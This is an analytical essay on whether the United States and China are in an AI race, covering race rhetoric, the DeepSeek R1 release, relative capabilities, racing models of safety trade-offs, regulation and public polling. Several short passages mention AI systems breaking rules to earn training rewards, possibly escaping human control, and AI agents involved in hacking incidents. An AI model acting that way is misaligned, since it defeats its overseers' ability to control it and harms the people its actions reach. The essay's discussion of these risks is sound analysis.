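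Proposals became more ambitious after ChatGPT. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The comparison is more apt than the commission probably intended, because for much of the war the United States was racing a competitor that had largely given up. It started the Manhattan Project partly out of fear of a German atomic bomb. American leaders were right to worry, since they couldn't have known in 1942 that Germany was nowhere near building one.

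The most conspicuous use of the war frame came on January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, when Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale had received a $249 million deal from the Department of Defense in 2022. Five months after the advertisement, Wang joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence, so he has taken part in all three contests.

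American politicians of both parties describe AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell as telling the same hearing that "we want to win against China". In a clip that opens the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Some headlines also still call it a war, such as the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, over an article about a congressional hearing on chip smuggling.

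### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free download in Apple's US App Store. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Investors had begun to wonder whether good AI needed so many chips, and on January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

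Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's report that training V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Commentators compared this with American budgets of billions, but DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied in an essay that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the usual decline in the industry's costs. He had a commercial reason to play down a cheap competitor, though the dates support his account.

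The Sputnik comparison is wrong about the order of events. The Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States did, whereas R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek also explained its method and let anyone download the model, while the Soviet Union kept its rocket designs secret. R1 was evidence that a Chinese company could follow closely and cheaply, which is bad news for an American company that hopes to charge high prices, but it didn't put China ahead.

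Americans drew opposite lessons from R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which Sacks thought had "hamstrung American AI companies". Amodei concluded that chip export controls mattered even more, and neither man seems to have changed his views because of DeepSeek.

### Did technology companies promote the story?

In *When the chips are down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim reconstruct where the American story came from, tracing how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Lu sets out much of the evidence in the article for Transformer, which draws on advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony, and the financial and career links between companies, foundations and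 government.

As early as 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

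The study shows convincingly that companies used the story and often stood to gain from it. It is weaker evidence that they caused Washington to believe it. Anyone who looks for companies invoking China will find examples, but these don't show what officials would have thought without the companies' influence. Officials could read China's 2017 plan for themselves, and armies take an interest in rivals' weapons without being lobbied. He and Heeks, who reviewed writing about an "AI cold war" for St. Antony's International Review, found that governments and policy commentators did much to shape that story by treating AI as a matter of national security. They also report critics' complaint that the story serves technology firms and defense contractors.

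The companies also disagreed about how the government should respond to the race. Anthropic wanted it to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia wanted to sell them there. In a single industry campaign, their positions would presumably have been more consistent. Transformer has its own interests, which Lu discloses. Its main funder is the foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which also paid for some of the research groups and fellowships that, in her account, shaped Biden's policy.

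None of this settles whether the story is true, just as Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't refute his claim about AGI.

### What China's government says about AGI

In August 2025 the Chinese government issued its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative. According to Transformer, the strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It sets targets for use, such as getting smart devices and agents to more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Its main aims are economic growth and coping with an aging population.

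In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's national legislature adopted in March 2026, the government promises to encourage several technologies, including agents and robots, and to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post that quotes the passage, points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. But the consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), considers the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Communist Party's Politburo had already called for attention to AGI in April 2023.

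Some of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests something useful in many industries rather than a rival to the human mind. But Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), so the ambitious reading isn't just a foreign misunderstanding.

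Official Chinese comparisons suggest that using AI widely matters more than building it first. China's economic planning agency has likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and *A vision for AI development* (2026), a commentary from the state magazine Beijing Review, uses the same three examples. A country benefits from electricity by wiring its factories, and it hardly matters now who built the first power station. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the Five-Year Plan prioritizes practical applications over an exclusive focus on the most advanced models.

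There is also evidence on the other side. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, argues that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the plan pledges "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI and other fields. The defense publisher Janes reports that it also prioritizes what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare, with a growing role for AI and unmanned systems. In July, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, interprets as a sign that AI has become a pillar of his geopolitical strategy. China's government clearly wants power from AI, but it hasn't said that it expects to get it by reaching AGI first.

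Published plans can't rule out a secret program, so Lu looks at actions instead. Lu finds no concerted attempt by the Chinese state to pool the country's computing power, which a serious government effort to build AGI would need. This is a good test, but the United States hasn't visibly met it either. Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 was presented with a comparison to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in science. In both countries, companies are the ones trying to build AGI.

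Several of those companies are Chinese. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have similar ambitions. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in an essay Rendall and his co-authors quote, says that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That fits the public record on the Chinese government but is too dismissive of China's laboratories, though some prominent Chinese scientists share LeCun's doubt that enlarging language models is the way to AGI.

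### How big is the American lead?

The answer depends heavily on what one measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* counts 40 notable AI models produced in the United States in 2024, 15 in China and three in Europe. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares spending. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centers with Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate how far the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best closed models available to the public.

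| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models in 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| Planned spending | $650 billion in 2026 (four companies) | More than $53 billion over three years (Alibaba) |
| Capacity of a leading data center | Colossus 2 = 100 | Horinger = about 7 |
| Best public model | Sets the standard | About 3 months behind |

The four American companies plan to spend about $160 billion each in one year, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual rate. Surprisingly, this large difference in money and computing power produces a gap of only three months. Following costs less than leading because a follower knows what works and can avoid the leader's failed experiments. Chinese companies may also copy American models. According to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, witnesses told Congress that these companies query American models on a huge scale and use the answers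 to train their own, a method known as distillation.

The figure for Horinger also understates what Chinese laboratories can use, because they have rented Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 makes renting them harder. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad completely. That suggests computing power still matters a great deal. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, a 2026 paper, finds that earlier controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain. But according to Phenomenal World (2025), they spurred Chinese innovation at least as much as they contained it.

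Three months probably understates China's lag. Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, and open models still score far lower than closed ones on ARC-AGI-3. American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, the gap was small enough by July that Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American policy as at a crossroads.

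### The case that the race is real

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a race in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can do AI research. A lead of a few months would then become a huge lead in ability, and the leader could build weapons that overwhelm even a nuclear-armed rival. He expects the Chinese government to understand this eventually and to mobilize. He therefore argues that the United States has to stay ahead and, once it is clearly winning, should offer China a share of the benefits in return for an agreement on safety and nonproliferation.

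A small calculation shows why months could matter so much:

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the ability of the best systems doubles every four months, which is close to the recent pace of METR's time horizons, a three-month lead makes the leader's systems about 1.7 times as capable as the follower's. If automated research cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead would make them about 90 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the contest may not stay close even though it is close today.

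Some of Aschenbrenner's argument looks stronger than it did in 2024. AI now does a real share of AI research, and METR thinks this has probably helped to speed up progress at Anthropic. Other parts look weaker or remain untested. American laboratories haven't pulled away from Chinese ones, and China's government hasn't visibly mobilized to build AGI. Three months is also a short time to turn better software into weapons, and the follower could steal the software during that time. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage temporary. They also mention the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about manufacturing, nuclear forces and espionage, and building a better language model can't resolve it.

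Amodei's version depends less on a single dramatic moment. He warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and try to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. This argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since even ordinary industrial advantages have decided wars. Restrictions on Chinese competitors would also help Anthropic's business.

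Several Trump administration officials believe there is an AI race but doubt that reaching AGI is what decides it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", from chips to models, instead of China's. Selling Nvidia chips to a Chinese company can therefore count as a small victory for Sacks, because it keeps the company dependent on American hardware, although it is a defeat by Amodei's definition. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, a decision that would be hard to explain if his government believed that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world.

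The contest over adoption is easy to observe, and China is doing well in it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese models had passed American ones in share of open-model downloads, about 17% to 16%. Downloads bring in little money, and American companies still earn far more from AI. But a government in Asia or Africa that wants a capable model on its own computers may well choose a free Chinese one. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes how both countries are increasingly seeking partners in Southeast Asia. This competition for market share has no obvious end, and it resembles Google's rivalry with Microsoft more than the Manhattan Project.

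### Which contest does the evidence support?

All three contests exist, but only the one between companies trying to build AGI first is much like a race. Their leaders say they want to be first, and the companies respond quickly to one another. Most of the leading contestants are American, and Chinese laboratories are close behind with less money. Whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage depends on how far AI speeds up its own development, which nobody knows yet.

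The US and Chinese governments are serious rivals over chips, weapons, markets and influence, but the evidence doesn't support the more frightening claim that both are racing to AGI. That could change, and a government that joined such a race would probably show it by taking control of scarce chips, stopping its companies from publishing their models, and restricting what its researchers can tell foreigners. Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. However, a Financial Times headline from July 2026, in a reading list that accompanies the Hoover Institution's *AI’s Wider Availability Is Good for China*, reports that Beijing was consulting companies on ways to keep its advanced technologies and best start-ups out of Western hands. Believing there is a race can also help cause one, since a Chinese official who reads that America is in a "race to achieve global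 dominance" has a reason to compete.

"War" is the wrong word for any part of the AI competition between the United States and China. Their armies are adopting AI, and export controls are meant to hurt, but the two countries still trade in the chips they are supposedly fighting over. In 2026 they were also considering official talks about the dangers of AI.

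## What does talk of a race do to safety and policy?

Calling AI development a race could do harm even if nobody is racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. Suppose a minister wrongly believes that a rival country is six months from a decisive weapon. She may cancel a round of safety tests and forbid her scientists to attend a joint conference, and the rival government may then suspect that she is hiding something.

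A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that a shared belief in a race is more dangerous than falling behind, because the belief leads everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning one that comes true because people act on it. How much harm the belief does depends on how developers respond to rivalry.

### Trading safety for speed

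*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

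A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When there are two teams and both know each other's capabilities, the result is:

leader's safety = capability gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader can't be much safer without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while losing would be worth only 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. When the leader chooses 0.4, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to catch up. That would be worth 0.2,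 the same as losing (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower has no reason to try.

If enmity rises to 1 while the technology and the gap stay the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Those results are for one particular gap. If there are two teams and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster.

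| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk in every row, and more competitors usually raise it too. With an enmity of 1 and known capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether a small cut in safety would make any difference. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

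### How war language could matter

Enmity is an attitude, so talk can change it. In the worked example, the follower's enmity matters most, because the leader cuts its precautions to stop the follower from overtaking. If American companies are ahead, talk in Washington of an "AI war" could therefore do much of its damage by persuading Chinese developers that an American victory would be a catastrophe for them. Exaggerating how close the rival is could have a similar effect, because a leader who believed the gap was 0.1 instead of 0.2 would halve its precautions.

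Some people might prefer a disaster to defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison of this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, it corresponds to an enmity above 1, which they mention but leave out of their analysis.

High enmity isn't necessarily a mistake, however. If a rival really would use AI to impose a dictatorship, the danger comes from a real conflict that milder language wouldn't remove. The model also provides no evidence that headlines affect what engineers do. Google and Microsoft rushed out flawed chatbots in February 2023, but they were competing for the same users and would probably have hurried however journalists described the competition.

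In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out that the model also makes two extreme assumptions: that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In their version, luck also helps to decide the winner, and the loser's carelessness can hurt everyone. When luck matters more, cutting corners brings less benefit and races become less dangerous. Knowing a rival's capability can then make teams safer, because many discover that they are too far apart for a little extra haste to matter. But higher enmity still raises the risk, so that result doesn't depend on the two assumptions.

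The model also assumes that safety always slows development, but some precautions improve the product, and competition encourages those. Training with human feedback, for example, made InstructGPT both more truthful and more useful. The model is more relevant to precautions that customers don't notice, such as spending a month checking whether a system would help someone make a biological weapon.

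### The race as an argument against rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Scott Wiener, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models because AI was so important to American competitiveness and national security. Anthropic, which worries at least as much about China, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

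Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The veto is therefore weak evidence of the race argument's influence. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

Talk of a race is much more prominent in federal policy. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race. According to Arbel and Tokson, the plan promised to cut "red tape" and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidance. But it also supported tests for national security risks and research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so an administration that wants to win a race can still fund safety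 work, especially work that doesn't delay products.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further when he ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the problem of making AI do what people intend. Hegseth was openly making almost exactly the trade in Armstrong's model, and he has the power to carry it out.

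In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. A lobbyist argued that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down in its race with China, and the same argument appeared in advertisements. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Politicians of both parties talk about beating China, but many evidently don't think this requires giving up state laws.

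In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri examines the reasoning behind such proposals, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense, he argues, only if three assumptions are true:

1. Moving faster produces a lead that lasts.
2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
3. A country that moves fast without safeguards is more secure overall.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting American lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. China's lag of about three months in late 2026 fits this. But a short lead is also easy to lose. A rule that delayed American models by four months could put China ahead, while a two-week delay would hardly matter, so it is important to know how long a delay a particular rule would cause.

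On the second assumption, he claims too much when he says that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, since both also benefited from subsidies and cheaper batteries. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which supports the more modest conclusion that good rules don't have to hurt competitiveness much. California's experience so far is consistent with that. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by METR's estimate progress at Anthropic, a California company, has sped up since then. But SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so this is weak evidence about the effects of stricter rules.

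Abiri's strongest argument is against the third assumption. China isn't the only threat to American security. If a terrorist used an American model to design a virus, the model's superiority to its Chinese competitors wouldn't protect Americans. Deregulation could remove safeguards against such misuse, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

### Three dangers

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. One is that the United States might lose. The other two are war and loss of control over the AI.

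A race could lead to war in several ways. As weapons and command systems became faster, governments might hand more decisions to AI, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to automate part of a nuclear response, and a country that felt it was falling behind might want something similar. A country's AI capability is also much harder to measure than its missile stockpile, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. One could also enter a crisis without knowing the other had already broken into its computers. Fear that superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal might make a government quicker to attack, even if the fear was mistaken.

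Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a country would start a war to stop a rival's AI program. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would attack a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary computing. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, or if a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, coincided with an AI race.

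The new danger is losing control of AI systems, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable one will pursue the goals its developers intended. Current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training. A race would leave less time to solve this problem and could let the least cautious developer determine what happens to everyone. It would also encourage secrecy, so researchers in one country might not learn what had gone wrong in another.

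People disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and Rendall and colleagues don't treat escape as certain. Their argument holds as long as the risk is too large to ignore and haste increases it. The argument also shows a problem with treating the three dangers together, because going faster might reduce the chance of losing the race while increasing the chance of losing control. A government's policy therefore depends on which it fears more.

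### The case for competing

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should race partly for safety. In his view, "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use some of its lead to make its AI safe. The racing model supports this argument. With an enmity of 0.5, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6. Export controls on chips could therefore make AI development safer by slowing China's progress.

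But the controls might also make Chinese developers more hostile. If enmity rose to 1 while the gap grew to 0.3, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. In this model, the controls improve safety only if they widen the gap by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the leading country to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so. They add that China might attack before the United States had finished, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could protect against a dictator abroad but could also help one at home.

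Another argument for competing is that falling behind would be harmful. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). A less extreme concern is that a country that depended on a rival's AI might have worse cyber defenses and weaker weapons, and would be vulnerable if the rival cut off access. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, and that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because the knowledge spreads through papers, staff who change jobs, and copying. An AI that could improve itself might produce a more durable lead, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow its improvement.

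The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that moving faster might make the world more stable. She thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI when nobody knows who is ahead or what the technology can do, because governments are then more likely to miscalculate. In the same collection, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that unrestrained competition risks disaster. Kreps is probably right that uncertainty is dangerous, but reaching AGI may not end it. Executives and researchers couldn't agree in September 2026 whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and rival intelligence agencies would be unlikely to do better with less information.

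The strongest objection to restraint, especially to a long pause by one country, is that others may not match it. If the United States stopped developing AI and China continued, China could catch up in a few months. A treaty would require each side to check what the other was doing, which could become harder if better algorithms eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

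The race with China is a much weaker argument against modest rules. Suppose every American company had to spend an extra month testing each major model before release. If research continued during that month, the best public American models would still be about two months ahead of China's. A shared rule would also let American companies test for longer without falling behind each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other within weeks, so either would lose users if it alone waited a month. Talk of a race with China can therefore stop the government from slowing a race between American companies, even when the American lead is large enough to allow it.

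The losses could still add up if testing took researchers away from the next model, or if AI began to improve so fast that a month became a large advantage. A sensible rule would depend on the size of the lead. Arbel and Tokson similarly ask governments to weigh the costs and benefits of AI, as they do for cars or medicines, instead of treating any delay as a defeat.

### Cooperation during the rivalry

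The United States and China showed in 2026 that they could compete and still cooperate on safety, at least in small ways. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had held their "first AI dialogue", though Biden administration officials had already met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. At a Washington summit that ended on September 25, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would be in November.

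Such a channel could be useful. Earlier in the year, AI agents from OpenAI were involved in a hacking incident at another American company, Hugging Face. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if officials had used the channel often enough to trust it.

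The Washington summit produced modest results. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details", and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. The two governments also used different terms for the subject. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement the same day referred only to artificial intelligence.

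Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

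The US both competed and cooperated with China in the week of that meeting. On Monday, November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. On Friday, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent expected competition to have no effect on the agreement. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

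It isn't clear how much the two leaders agreed to. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. Arbel and Tokson mention that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

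None of these measures requires either country to slow down. This may be why they were possible, and it suggests that talk of a race limits cooperation but doesn't prevent it. Rivals could do more without slowing down. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think governments should share methods for controlling AI for the same reason. Competing companies have also cooperated. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behavior and published what they found.

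## How do hype and fear affect what the public expects?

Donald Trump's reluctance to add guardrails in September 2026 put him at odds with most Americans. That month, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slow, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, so the race seems to matter less to voters than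 to politicians.

Few voters have tested the latest models themselves. Much of what they hear about AI comes from companies that sell it and people who warn against it, and both sometimes exaggerate.

### Hype in promises and warnings

Hype is expressing more confidence than the evidence supports. An executive who says AI will certainly do all office work within two years is hyping it, since even the best agents still fail at most projects in the Remote Labor Index. A critic who says AI will certainly destroy all office jobs by then relies on the same forecast, with no better evidence.

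Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this second kind of exaggeration "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He argued that critics often accept a company's account of what its product can do and merely add terrible consequences. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's jokes about Meta's "mind-control ray". Meta benefits when investors believe its advertising is irresistible, so a critic who warns of mind control helps its sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the same suspicion to stories about an AGI that launches nuclear weapons.

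Vinsel also thinks criti-hype wastes researchers' time. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his 2024 complaint that academics who talk about injustice often study fashionable "emerging" technologies that hardly anyone uses yet, instead of the ones hurting people now.

But a warning can be correct. Vinsel gives critics a good reason to check whether a product can do what its maker claims, but not to assume that it can't. People who warned in 2023 that language models would help hackers were taking the companies' claims seriously. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organizations. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, but the people who warned of the danger had been right.

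Hype means claiming more than the evidence supports. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of a disaster, says so, and asks for precautions isn't hyping anything, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. People who dismiss AI can be as guilty of hype as those who promote it. For example, anyone who was certain in 2023 that a next-token predictor would never contribute to mathematics was going beyond the evidence.

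### What Americans tell pollsters

Answers about AI depend a lot on the choices pollsters offer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of randomly selected participants. He leaves out polls that anyone can join because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did. The table shows three of the surveys Roser compares.

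| Survey (2026) | Adults | Choice | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% |

When a survey offers no middle answer, the share of positive responses is nearly four times as high. Negative answers still outnumber positive ones in every survey, so the direction of opinion doesn't depend on the wording. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 42% of Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expect a positive one.

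In a national poll, Quinnipiac University asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all. Roser concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. This is fair, but "could potentially" covers even small risks, so a person who puts the risk at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned.

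The question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten people, so the 73% can include people who fear that a terrorist will design a virus with a chatbot but think superintelligence is a fantasy. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people.

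A differently worded question produced a much lower number. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov asked about any technology and used "will" instead of Quinnipiac's "could potentially". The wording may explain only part of the gap, because YouGov also recruits its panel differently and Quinnipiac's poll followed a series of warnings about rogue agents.

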